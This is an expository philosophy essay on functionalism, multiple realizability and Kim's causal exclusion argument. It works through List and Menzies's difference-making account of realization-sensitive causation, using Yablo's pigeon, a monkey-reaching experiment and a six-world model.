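# When a Cause's Effects Depend on Its Physical Realizer: Matter, Antimatter and Silicon Realizers of Mental States

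## Mental states defined by what they do, and the physical states that realize them

Many events can be described at two levels. When a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, neurons in its brain fire in a particular pattern. When two bodies collide, particular atoms meet. Philosophers use the term *realizer* for the lower-level physical state in virtue of which a higher-level state is present on a given occasion. The same higher-level state could often have had a different realizer. For example, the monkey could have had the same intention with a slightly different pattern of firing. Changing the realizer would sometimes preserve the higher-level state's effects and sometimes alter them.

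Which of the two holds in a given case is a general question about causation, but it is most pressing in the philosophy of mind. The dominant theory there, functionalism, defines a mental state by its causes and effects and leaves open what it is made of. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Jaegwon Kim (2005) called functionalism "arguably still the orthodoxy" on how mind and body relate, though he was a sharp critic of how most functionalists understand it.

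### Pain as a causal role

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines pain, in a deliberately simple way, by its causes and effects. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the pain to end, and it causes wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. On this definition, any creature with such an internal state can be in pain, and it is in pain whenever it is in that state.

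The clauses about belief, desire and anxiety are there because mental states have no fixed behaviour of their own. An earlier school, logical behaviourism, tried to define them by dispositions to behave, with no mention of anything inside. Critics replied that a man may believe it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he likes singing in the rain. What a belief makes him do depends on what else he believes and wants. Functionalists therefore define mental states together, each partly by its links to the others. That looks circular, and the philosopher David Lewis removed the circle with a device he took from Frank Ramsey. Join all the generalizations about pain into one sentence, replace each name of a mental state with a variable, and claim that something satisfies the result:

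∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

Here x replaces "pain", and y, z and w replace the terms for the belief, the desire and the anxiety. (A fuller theory would add clauses to distinguish y, z and w.) The formula therefore contains no mental terms and, like the original statement, no words for any material. The causal relations in the formula are the *defining relations* of pain. A pain will also have other effects, such as changing the reading of a brain scanner, but these are not part of what makes it a pain.

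In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) instead treated an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a system with a table that gives, for each inner state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of the next inner state and of each motor output. The table identifies the inner states only by their place in this pattern of probabilities and leaves their physical makeup open. Putnam did, however, assume a definite physical specification for the sense organs and motor organs.

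Suppose that the stimulation of C-fibres, the philosophers' stock example of neural activity, plays the pain role in humans. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state or other that plays this role. A human and a creature with a quite different nervous system can then be in the same mental state, which is the main reason many functionalists hold this view. Realizer functionalists identify pain in humans with the C-fibre stimulation itself. They give up the claim that the two creatures share a mental state, but they can easily explain how pain makes anyone wince, since C-fibre stimulation is a physical cause like any other.

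### Supervenience

The usual account of how a role relates to its realizer is supervenience. One family of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates the idea with a Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer. The dots on the page determine the picture, so the picture cannot change unless some dot changes.

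Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, state the strong form of supervenience that matters for the mind. Necessarily, if anything has a mental property M at some time, it has some physical property P at that time, and necessarily anything that has P has M. P is then a supervenience base of M.

The second "necessarily" runs only from P to M. M can occur on another occasion with a different base, so several physical states can go with one mental state. Kim points out that functionalists have their own reason to accept supervenience: two systems with the same physical constitution will be causally indistinguishable in every physical setting, so if one has a state that fills the pain role, the other does too. The same reasoning shows that the base must include more than the phrase "C-fibre stimulation" suggests, since a C-fibre in a dish produces no belief or wince. The philosopher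 Sydney Shoemaker therefore distinguished a state's core realizer, the item that occupies the place marked x, from its total realizer, which also includes the rest of the system that enables the item to play its part.

### Octopuses, Martians and silicon

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a mental kind as *multiply realizable* if it actually or possibly has more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer. The *grain* of a description, meaning how finely it divides things up, affects which realizers count as relevantly different, and so how much multiple realization there is to find. Even one brain may realize the same intention differently from one morning to the next when described neuron by neuron, but may not when described by region.

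The words "actually or possibly" cover two different claims. The hippocampus realizes memory in humans, and structures called mushroom bodies realize it in bees. If memory is the same kind of thing in both animals, it actually has two realizers. The encyclopedia's other example, memory in an implanted silicon chip, is so far only possible.

Putnam argued against the brain-state theory, on which pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no physically possible creature without the capacity for pain could be in. The laws of nature would also have to guarantee that any extraterrestrial that feels pain is in the same state. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells to be almost identical,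 and the physical state for pain might have evolved in a similar way. But the brain-state theorist makes this claim for every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that a state such as hunger would provide one. The theorist could still count "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

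Later writers put the argument more compactly. In the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* it runs:

1. Some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The second premise rests on the logic of identity. If pain were C-fibre stimulation, nothing could have one without the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* observes, a possible case of pain without C-fibre stimulation is therefore enough to refute the identity. This is why the literature so often uses imaginary examples, such as silicon androids and Martians with green slime in their heads.

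The evidence for the actual cases is weaker than the textbook list suggests. In one well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics answered that the function was not quite the same, because the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones. They added that the realizer was not quite different either, because the auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Anyone who offers a real case has to avoid both objections.

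The imagined cases have the opposite problem. An android's circuits are plainly a different material from nerve tissue, but being able to imagine an android that winces shows at most that the description contains no contradiction. The brain-state theorists whom Putnam attacked held that pain is a brain state as a matter of natural law, so a counterexample to their view has to be physically possible. Whether silicon can in fact stand in the relations that define human pain is a question for physics and neuroscience, and the thought experiment assumes that it can.

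Lewis accepted that pain has different realizers in different creatures and denied that this undermines the identity theory. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are compatible if the first is about this week and the second about last week. In the same way, pain may be C-fibre firing in humans and something else in molluscs. This reply is consistent, but it implies, as realizer functionalism does in general, that humans and molluscs do not share a mental state in the full sense. They share only a role, which a different state fills in each.

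### The exclusion argument

Many philosophers who found Putnam's argument convincing settled on non-reductive physicalism. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, divide it into three theses: mental properties are not identical to physical properties, because they have several physical realizers; they nevertheless supervene on physical properties; and they are causes and effects. Kim argued that anyone who accepts the first two must reject the third. We rely on the third thesis in much of ordinary life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, the pain of a sprained ankle causes someone to open the freezer and look for an ice pack.

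The argument rests on two principles. *Causal closure* is the principle that any physical event with a cause at a certain time has a physical cause at that time. The *exclusion principle*, in the formulation List and Menzies adopt from Kim, is that if a property F is causally sufficient for a property G, then no distinct property that supervenes on F causes G. Let M be a mental property, such as pain, and B a piece of behaviour, such as opening the freezer.

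1. Suppose that M causes B.
2. B is physical and has a cause, so by causal closure some physical property P is causally sufficient for B.
3. P is, plausibly, the very property on which M supervenes on this occasion.
4. M is not identical to P, since M is multiply realizable.
5. By the exclusion principle, M does not cause B.
6. Step 5 contradicts step 1, so no mental property that is distinct from its physical base causes behaviour.

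Non-reductive physicalists cannot avoid the exclusion principle by replying that M and P are two separate causes of B. Kim's wording of the principle does make an exception for overdetermination, as when a house burns down because someone drops a lit match just as lightning strikes, and either would have sufficed alone. But the match and the lightning are independent, whereas M and P are not, because given supervenience, P cannot occur without M.

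Kim extended the argument to cases in which one mental state causes another. Suppose that pain causes a desire for relief. The desire also has a physical base, and pain can cause the desire only by causing that base. But pain's own physical base is already sufficient to cause the desire's base, so pain itself again contributes nothing. This bears on the definition of pain, because the tendency to produce that desire is one of pain's defining relations. A role functionalist can answer that the Ramsey formula assigns those relations to the first-order states that fill the places x, y, z and w, and that these states still cause one another even if the role property causes nothing. That reading preserves the definition, but pain, understood as the role property, would still not cause anyone to wince.

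Morris (2022) explains in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* that Kim accepted that there are mental causes and gave up non-reductive physicalism for a more reductionist view. Others have challenged Kim's premises. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri contend that he relies on an unstated assumption about when two events count as one. This matters because distinct properties need not make distinct events. Some non-reductive physicalists hold that a single brain event has both a neural and a mental property. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that assuming otherwise comes close to assuming that non-reductive physicalism is false.

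List and Menzies use a real case to challenge the exclusion principle. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in a region of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach. From these recordings, their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by chance. Average firing rates encode the intention, and very different sequences of firing can produce the same average, so one intention has many possible realizers at the level of single neurons. The exclusion principle implies that the particular sequence on a given occasion caused the reach and the intention did not.

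List and Menzies deny that this follows. Both sides had generally assumed that the principle could be settled by reflecting on the concept of a cause. List and Menzies take a cause to be what makes the difference to its effect, and on that account even a revised, more defensible version of the principle holds in some causal systems and fails in others. To distinguish these systems, they divide causal relations into two sorts. A relation is *realization-insensitive* when the effect does not depend on which realizer the higher-level cause has, and *realization-sensitive* when it does.

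Functionalists define a mental state by its effects, so it is puzzling how those effects could depend on the state's physical realizer. A physical state realizes pain only if it stands in pain's defining relations, and a state that didn't produce pain's effects would apparently not realize pain. Yet every realizer also has physical effects that the definition of pain doesn't mention. For example, active nerve tissue uses oxygen and a working chip gives off heat. The effects that the definition does mention are only tendencies, which can be described more coarsely or more finely.

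## When a cause depends on how it is realized: the definition and its proof

Whether an effect depends on the realizer of its cause is a question about what would have happened with a different realizer. The difference-making account of causation in List and Menzies (2009) suits this question because it consists of claims about what would have happened with and without the cause.

### The pigeon

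The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the best-known example of difference-making in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. An experimenter shows her a crimson one (scarlet in some versions) and she pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that the target's red colour caused the pecking and that the particular shade did not. The shade is too specific, because someone who learned only that crimson caused the pecking might think Sophie would have ignored any other shade of red. Yablo called a cause with the right amount of detail *proportional* to its effect.

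Kim's exclusion principle gives the opposite verdict. Being red supervenes on being crimson, and the target's being crimson was sufficient for the pecking, so the principle excludes redness as a cause. List and Menzies think that this is plainly the wrong answer, and they capture Yablo's idea with two conditions. A property F causes a property G if and only if F meets both:

- **Presence condition:** G is present in every relevantly similar situation in which F is present.
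- **Absence condition:** G is absent from every relevantly similar situation in which F is absent.

Redness meets both. Being crimson fails the absence condition, because in some similar situations the target is scarlet and Sophie still pecks.

A drug example from the same article shows how the two conditions determine how specifically to describe a cause. The possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and a patient recovers on any dose of 150 mg or more. Suppose a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The cause is "a dose of at least 150 mg", because only that description meets both the presence and absence conditions. "A dose of more than 50 mg" fails the presence condition because a patient on 100 mg stays ill. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition because a patient on 200 mg also recovers.

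Not everyone accepts these conditions. Kim thinks causation is production, which he regards as a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy* that the conditions are too strict. They prefer James Woodward's condition, on which X causes Y if at least one intervention on X would change Y. Changing the target from crimson to green would stop the pecking, so on Woodward's condition the crimson colour and the red colour both cause the pecking. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri would keep the stricter conditions as a requirement on good causal explanations. The results below are about difference-making causes, so someone who means something else by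 "cause" can accept the proofs and still reject the conclusions about the mind.

### Nested spheres of similar worlds

List and Menzies use David Lewis's possible-worlds semantics to make "relevantly similar" precise enough for a proof. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and an F-world is a world in which F is present. Nested spheres of worlds surround the actual world, and the worlds inside a sphere are more similar to the actual world than the worlds outside it. The largest sphere contains every world under consideration. If a property is present in some world, there is a smallest sphere that contains a world where it is present.

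The *closest F-worlds* are the F-worlds in the smallest sphere that contains any. The conditional "if F were present, G would be present", written F □→ G, is true when G is present in all the closest F-worlds. The presence condition becomes F □→ G, and the absence condition becomes ¬F □→ ¬G, where ¬ means "not". List and Menzies also bar backtracking, which is inferring from the absence of one effect that its cause is absent, and from there that the cause's other effects are absent too.

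List and Menzies depart from Lewis on the innermost sphere. Lewis put only the actual world in it, reasoning that no other world is as similar to the actual world as that world is to itself. If F and G are both actually present, the actual world is then the only closest F-world, so the presence condition, F □→ G, is automatically true. In the drug example, "a dose of more than 50 mg" would count as the cause of the recovery. List and Menzies require only *weak centring*, which means that the actual world belongs to every sphere, but the innermost sphere may also contain other worlds that differ from it only in ways that do not matter. Philosophers dispute both this change and which differences matter.

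### The monkey

The same reasoning applies to intentions. List and Menzies take the example of the reaching monkeys from Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008). *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam 2004) describes the experiment. The Caltech group implanted electrodes in three monkeys. In each trial, a target flashed on a screen and the monkey had to remember its position. While the monkey waited, a program read 900 milliseconds of neural activity and decoded which target the monkey intended to reach for. If the decoded target was correct, the program placed a cursor there and the monkey got a reward. The experimenters aborted any trial in which the monkey moved its hand while waiting.

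According to Musallam, the 67.5% accuracy that List and Menzies cite came from 16 neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, not from the parietal reach region, the area they discuss. It covers 310 trials in which the program identified the target without a reach. Eight neurons from the parietal reach region gave 64.4% accuracy with four targets and 63.6% with six. These corrections don't weaken the example, and in one way they strengthen it, because they show that the intention can be present and readable when no movement follows.

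Let I₁ be the monkey's intention to reach for a certain target, A₁ the reach, and N₁₁ the exact pattern of firing that realizes the intention on this occasion. Other patterns, N₁₂, N₁₃ and so on, could have realized the same intention. List and Menzies argue that the intention causes the reach, because in the closest worlds with I₁ the monkey reaches, and in the closest worlds without I₁ it doesn't. N₁₁ fails the absence condition, because if that exact pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one would have realized the intention and the monkey would still have reached.

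The experiment supports this last step only indirectly. Nobody held a monkey's intention fixed while changing the firing pattern to see whether the reach still followed. The claim that it would have followed is inferred from the view that average firing rates encode the intention. The program was also wrong in about a third of the trials with eight targets, while List and Menzies treat the causal relations as deterministic for simplicity.

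### When both levels are causes

A defender of exclusion could accept all this and still defend a better version of the principle. Kim's version compares being causally *sufficient* for an effect with *causing* it, which are different relations. List and Menzies therefore formulate a *revised exclusion principle* that replaces both relations with difference-making: if F and F* are distinct properties and F* supervenes on F, then F and F* do not both cause G.

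Such a principle rules out a higher-level property and its realizer both causing the effect, but it doesn't determine which of them to reject as a cause. Philosophers usually interpret it to mean that if the realizer causes the effect, the higher-level property does not. It is logically equivalent to say that if the higher-level property causes the effect, its realizer does not.

To test it, let M be a mental property, N the neural property that realizes M in the actual world, and B a piece of behaviour. The actual world contains N, and every N-world is an M-world. List and Menzies prove that M and N *both* cause B if and only if three conditions hold:

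1. B is present in all the closest M-worlds.
2. B is absent from all the closest worlds without M.
3. B is absent from all the closest worlds without N that still contain M.

Conditions 1 and 2 just state that M causes B. The proof therefore has to show that, if M causes B, then N also causes B if and only if condition 3 holds.

N meets the presence condition whenever M does. The actual world contains both N and M, and it lies in the innermost sphere, so the closest N-worlds and the closest M-worlds are all in that sphere. Every N-world in that sphere is also an M-world. Therefore, if B is present in all the closest M-worlds, it is present in all the closest N-worlds.

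The absence condition requires B to be absent from the closest worlds without N. Every world without M also lacks N, so no smaller sphere contains a world without M. Any of the closest worlds without N that also lack M are therefore among the closest worlds without M, and condition 2 guarantees that B is absent from them. The rest contain M with a different realizer. N therefore meets the absence condition if and only if B is absent from these worlds too, which is what condition 3 requires.

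Some arrangements of worlds satisfy all three conditions, so the revised exclusion principle is not a truth about the concept of causation.

### Exclusion in both directions

When the principle does hold and there is a cause at one of the two levels, it may be at either level. *Downwards exclusion* occurs when M causes B and N does not. By the result just proved, this happens if and only if M causes B and B is present in some closest world without N that still contains M. The pigeon and the monkey are examples. In such cases List and Menzies call the higher-level property causally autonomous. These cases contradict an assumption philosophers often make, that a higher-level state causes something only because its realizer does.

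*Upwards exclusion* occurs when N causes B and M does not. List and Menzies show that, if N causes B, M can fail to do so in only two ways:

- B is absent from some closest M-world that lacks N.
- B is present in some closest world without M that lies outside the smallest sphere containing a world without N.

The proof again uses the two conditions on causes. Suppose that N causes B, and that M fails the presence condition because B is absent from some closest M-world. B is present in all the closest N-worlds, so that world cannot contain N and must contain M with another realizer. Suppose instead that M fails the absence condition because B is present in some closest world without M. That world also lacks N. But B is absent from all the closest worlds without N, so that world must be further away than they are.

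For a case of upwards exclusion, suppose Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson. Then crimson makes the difference, and redness does not, because some of the closest red targets are scarlet and she ignores them. *The chances of higher-level causation* (Kertész, 2019) recounts a less artificial case from Woodward. A croupier spins a roulette wheel with a certain kind of hand motion. Many combinations of tiny muscle movements could realize that motion, and where the ball lands depends on which of them occurs. The croupier can't cheat, because the muscle movements, not the kind of hand motion, cause the ball to land in a particular slot.

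List and Menzies give no example in which M fails only the absence condition, but one is easy to construct. Suppose Sophie pecks only at crimson and orange, and every world in the innermost sphere has a crimson target. The next sphere adds worlds with scarlet targets, which she ignores, and a still larger one adds worlds with orange targets, which she pecks. Being crimson then causes the pecking, but being red does not, because some of the closest non-red targets are orange and she pecks at those.

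### The definition

Condition 3 provides the definition. Suppose that M causes B and that N is M's actual realizer. The causal relation between M and B is:

- **Realization-sensitive** if B is absent from *all* the closest worlds without N that contain M.
- **Realization-insensitive** if B is present in *some* of the closest worlds without N that contain M.

C(¬N) is the set of closest worlds without N. The relation is realization-sensitive if C(¬N) ∩ M ⊆ ¬B, and realization-insensitive if C(¬N) ∩ M ∩ B is not empty. These conditions are negations of each other, so every higher-level causal relation meets exactly one of them. M and N are both causes if the relation is sensitive, but only M is a cause if it is insensitive.

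Under this definition, a causal relation is insensitive if at least one close alternative realizer preserves the effect, even if 99 out of a hundred equally close alternatives would lead to a different effect. The definition also applies only where M is a cause. Kertész says explicitly that in upwards exclusion there is no higher-level causal relation to call sensitive or insensitive. This is why the croupier example is not a case of realization-sensitive causation, even though where the ball lands depends heavily on the realizer of the hand motion.

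A wider term covers both the croupier's case and the sensitive ones. An effect is *realizer-dependent* if it follows with some possible realizers of the higher-level state but not with others. Even remote realizers count, so whether an effect is realizer-dependent does not depend on which worlds are close.

### A model with six worlds

In a small model that illustrates the verdicts, the monkey has the intention I₁, and the actual realizer is N₁₁. Besides the reach, the model includes two invented effects. A device attached to one neuron clicks only if the firing follows pattern N₁₁. A lamp attached to another neuron lights up with N₁₁ and N₁₂ but not with N₁₃.

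| World | Intention I₁? | Firing pattern | Reach | Click | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | N₁₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | N₁₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | N₁₂ | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | N₁₃ | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | some other | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | some other | no | no | no |

World 2 differs from the actual world only in something irrelevant, such as the temperature of the next room. In worlds 5 and 6 the monkey has no intention to reach for this target. The table does not settle how close the worlds are. Here are three possible arrangements, each listed from the innermost sphere outwards:

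- **Arrangement A:** worlds 1 and 2; then 3 and 4; then 5 and 6.
- **Arrangement B:** worlds 1, 2, 3 and 4; then 5 and 6.
- **Arrangement C:** worlds 1 and 2; then 5 and 6; then 3 and 4.

In arrangement A, the closest worlds with the intention are 1 and 2, and the closest without it are 5 and 6. All three effects occur in 1 and 2, and none occurs in 5 or 6, so the intention causes all three. The closest worlds without N₁₁ are 3 and 4, which both still contain the intention. The monkey reaches in both, so the reach is realization-insensitive and N₁₁ does not cause it. The device clicks in neither, so the click is realization-sensitive, and the intention and N₁₁ both cause it. The lamp lights up in world 3 but not in world 4. Its lighting up still counts as realization-insensitive, because the effect only has to occur in one of these two worlds.

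Arrangement B moves worlds 3 and 4 into the innermost sphere, so the closest worlds with the intention are now 1, 2, 3 and 4. The monkey reaches in all of them, so the intention still causes the reach. It no longer causes the click, because the click is absent from worlds 3 and 4. These are also the closest worlds without N₁₁, so N₁₁ causes the click, which makes this a case of upwards exclusion. Neither the intention nor N₁₁ causes the lamp to light up, because the intention fails the presence condition in world 4 and N₁₁ fails the absence condition in world 3.

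In arrangement C, the closest worlds without N₁₁ are 5 and 6, and neither contains the intention. None of the three effects occurs in either world, so the intention and N₁₁ each cause all three.

| Effect | Arrangement A | Arrangement B | Arrangement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | intention only (insensitive) | intention only (insensitive) | both (sensitive) |
| Click | both (sensitive) | pattern N₁₁ only | both (sensitive) |
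| Lamp | intention only (insensitive) | neither | both (sensitive) |

List and Menzies say that downwards exclusion requires B to be present in some of the closest worlds without N that contain M. Kertész argues that it must be present in *all* of them, because M could not be sufficient for B if B were absent from one of the closest M-worlds. That is right when some world in the innermost sphere contains M without N, as in arrangement B. In arrangement A, however, the innermost sphere contains only the actual realizer, so world 4 is one of the closest worlds without N₁₁ but not one of the closest worlds with the intention. The intention causes the lamp to light up although world 4 has no light, so "some" is correct.

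### What the definition requires of close worlds

The click changed from a realization-sensitive effect to a case of upwards exclusion when worlds 3 and 4 moved inwards. In general, *a higher-level cause can be realization-sensitive only if every closest world that contains it has the actual realizer.* Suppose that M causes B, that the relation is sensitive, and that some closest M-world lacks the actual realizer N. The closest M-worlds are in the innermost sphere, so this world is also one of the closest worlds without N. B is present in it because M causes B, but absent from it because the relation is sensitive. This is a contradiction, so every closest M-world has N.

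For a cause to be realization-sensitive, worlds with other realizers must therefore lie outside the innermost sphere, or else the higher-level state isn't a cause at all. For the sensitivity to concern what another realizer would do, one of those worlds must also be among the closest worlds without N. Arrangement A meets both conditions.

*If none of the closest worlds without N contains M, every higher-level causal relation that starts from M is trivially realization-sensitive.* The definition requires B to be absent from all the closest worlds without N that contain M, and when there are no such worlds, the requirement is met. This can give odd results. In arrangement C, the causal relation between the monkey's intention and its reach counts as realization-sensitive, although the monkey reaches in every world in which it has the intention, whatever the firing pattern. The relation counts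 as sensitive only because the closest worlds without N₁₁ are also worlds without the intention.

So neither realization-sensitivity nor realizer-dependence implies the other. In arrangement C, the reach is realization-sensitive but not realizer-dependent. In arrangement B, the click is realizer-dependent but not realization-sensitive, because the intention does not cause it. Even when a relation meets the definition, one must also know that some close world contains the same higher-level state with a different realizer before concluding that the effect varies with the realizer.

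### How special are the sensitive cases?

List and Menzies conclude that the revised exclusion principle fails only in "very special" systems. They expect most higher-level causal relations to be insensitive, because ordinary speakers want a causal claim to survive small changes in the circumstances. They give two examples from Lewis. In the first, someone fires a large-calibre bullet at a victim at point-blank range. The shot causes the death, and would have done so in almost any similar circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job, so another candidate moves to a distant city, meets her husband there and has children. Without the letter, one of her descendants would never have lived and so would never have died. Yet people hesitate to say that the letter caused this death. Woodward attributes this to the countless small changes that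 would have broken the chain even with the letter in place. List and Menzies suggest that in special sciences such as psychology, a higher-level causal relation is similarly required to survive changes in how the cause is realized.

This claim is about which relations people are willing to call causal, and it doesn't imply that realizer-dependent effects are rare. A brain state has many effects like the click, including almost every electrode reading. If psychologists treat differences in realizer as irrelevant variation, they put alternatives with different realizers in the innermost sphere, as in arrangement B. The argument above then rules out realization-sensitive causation wherever such an alternative contains the mental state. The realizer-dependent effects still occur, but the mental state no longer counts as their cause.

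List and Menzies also suggest, in a note, that realization-sensitivity might be a plausible criterion for identifying a higher-level property with its realizer. If M and N were the same property, no world could contain M without N, so everything M causes would be trivially realization-sensitive. But realization-sensitivity does not imply identity. In arrangement A, the click is realization-sensitive, yet the intention and N₁₁ are different properties, because worlds 3 and 4 contain the intention without N₁₁. Kertész likewise argues that a multiply realized property and its realizer can both be causes without being identical.

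Insensitivity is much better evidence, because a single realization-insensitive effect refutes the identity of M and N. Such an effect requires a world that contains M without N. If the monkey would still have reached had a different firing pattern realized the same intention, then the intention is not the actual firing pattern, no matter how many of its other effects are sensitive.

For List and Menzies, whether non-reductive physicalism is true therefore depends on the causal system. If some of a system's mental states exclude their realizers as causes, all three theses of non-reductive physicalism are true of those states. If realizers always exclude the mental states as causes, and the two are never causes together, the thesis that mental states are causes is false of that system. In the remaining systems, the pattern of causes is compatible with both the reductive and the non-reductive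 view.

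## Which alternatives count as close, and other objections to the definition

In the six-world model, moving worlds nearer or further away changed what counted as a cause, even though each firing pattern still had the same effects. Critics have asked what determines these distances, and whether List and Menzies's difference-making is causation.

### Strong and weak centring

For the pigeon that pecks only at crimson, the verdict that crimson is the sole cause depends on weak centring, which lets worlds with scarlet targets into the innermost sphere. With Lewis's strong centring, the actual world is alone there, and the verdict changes:

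1. The target is actually red and the pigeon actually pecks. The actual world is the only closest world with a red target, so redness meets the presence condition.
2. In the closest worlds without a red target, the target is not crimson either, and she doesn't peck. Redness meets the absence condition too, so it causes the pecking.
3. In any of the closest worlds without a crimson target where the target is still red, it has another shade and she doesn't peck. The relation is therefore realization-sensitive, and crimson is also a cause.

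In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2017) notes the same contrast for a pigeon trained on scarlet. Both red and scarlet are causes on Lewis's account, but only scarlet is a cause on List and Menzies's.

The theorem about when both levels are causes also holds under strong centring, which is a special case of weak centring. But strong centring makes sensitive causes far more common. Sensitivity requires every closest world with the higher-level cause to have the actual realizer, and strong centring guarantees this. The monkey's intention would then cause the click in all three arrangements. List and Menzies's claim that the revised exclusion principle fails only in "very special" systems therefore depends on weak centring.

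Besides wanting a presence condition that rules something out, List and Menzies give two general reasons for the weak version. First, Lewis held that some obvious differences between worlds don't affect how close they are, so worlds that differ from ours only in those ways should be as close as our own. Second, "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply "if I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet", but strong centring makes the inference safe whenever both ingredients are actually in the tea. List and Menzies find this odd, because people use such conditionals to plan before they know which ingredients they will add.

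Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds neither reason convincing. Lewis had already pointed out that there may be no worlds that differ from ours *only* in respects that don't count. Someone who knows that the tea tastes sweet, and then learns that it contains both sugar and castor oil, has good reason to become more confident of the second conditional. Jäger also describes a case in which Anna bets Beth that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the light might easily have stayed off because the cable is brittle and the bulb loose.

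The bet is good evidence about the English word "if". It matters less for causation, because List and Menzies could state their conditions without conditionals, as they do at first, by referring to all relevantly similar situations. Jäger has another objection that applies to this version too. Suppose someone waves for a taxi. If the innermost sphere is small, the intention to wave and the more specific intention to wave for a taxi both cause the action. If the sphere also includes worlds where the person waves at a friend, only the specific intention does. If it grows to include worlds where a sudden weakness or a distraction stops the arm, neither does. Jäger shows that whenever a property and its realizer both cause an effect, some change to the innermost sphere leaves just one of them as a cause. Unless something fixes the sphere's size, a defender of the exclusion principle can always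 save the principle by resizing the sphere.

List and Menzies take their answer from Woodward's work on sensitive and insensitive causation. Woodward keeps Lewis's rule that "if c occurred, e would occur" is true whenever c and e both actually occur, but adds that the conditional is insensitive to the degree that it stays true across a broad range of background conditions that are not too improbable or far-fetched. The sensitivity of the whole causal claim is a weighted average of the sensitivity of this conditional and that of "if c did not occur, e would not occur", with most of the weight on the first. The relevant range of background conditions varies by discipline. Economists sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to hold under changes in what people know and in relative costs, and geneticists usually require one to hold under changes in the environment.

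List and Menzies believe that they and Woodward describe the same phenomenon in different terms. Woodward can say that redness causes the crimson-only pigeon to peck but that this causal relation is very sensitive, while they say that redness does not cause the pecking. Both accounts agree on what the pigeon would do with every target. List and Menzies's appeal to disciplines explains how the sphere gets its size, but it makes "M causes B" partly a claim about what a science treats as irrelevant variation.

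### Is the nearest alternative another realizer?

Weak centring leaves open what would have been there instead of the actual realizer. List and Menzies say that crimson doesn't cause the ordinary Sophie to peck, because a target that wasn't crimson would have been some other red. In Jäger's version, scientists put one crimson disk and one blue disk in a box, draw the crimson one at random and show it to Sophie, who pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue and she would not have pecked, so being crimson now meets both conditions.

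This is another form of arrangement C. None of the closest worlds without crimson contains a red disk, so redness trivially counts as a realization-sensitive cause, even though Sophie would peck at any red thing. Jäger borrows a similar example from Yablo, in which Socrates is such a sloppy drinker that if he had not guzzled the hemlock, he would not have drunk it at all. His death then depends on the guzzling, although drinking the hemlock slowly would also have killed him. List and Menzies could reply that in this box crimson separates the disk Sophie pecks from the disk she would ignore, but the other disk has no bearing on what Sophie responds to.

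Woodward has doubts about the monkey example too. McDonnell reports that in 2008 Woodward saw "no reason" to assume that another realizer would replace the actual one unless a specific backup mechanism guaranteed it. Whether another would replace it depends largely on how one imagines the actual firing pattern being absent. If one spike moved by a millisecond, the average rate would remain, and presumably the intention would too, but the intention would disappear if the neurons were silenced.

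Jäger proposes to replace List and Menzies's conditions with two that he adapts from Yablo:

- **Required:** x is required for y if, for every higher-level event z that x necessitates, y would not have occurred had z occurred without x.
- **Enough:** x is enough for y if no lower-level event that necessitates x is required for y.

A cause must be both required and enough for its effect. To test whether crimson is required, we ask what Sophie would do if the disk were red but not crimson. She would still peck, so crimson is not required, whatever else is in the box. For a pigeon that pecks only at crimson, crimson is required, so redness is not enough. These results hold even with strong centring.

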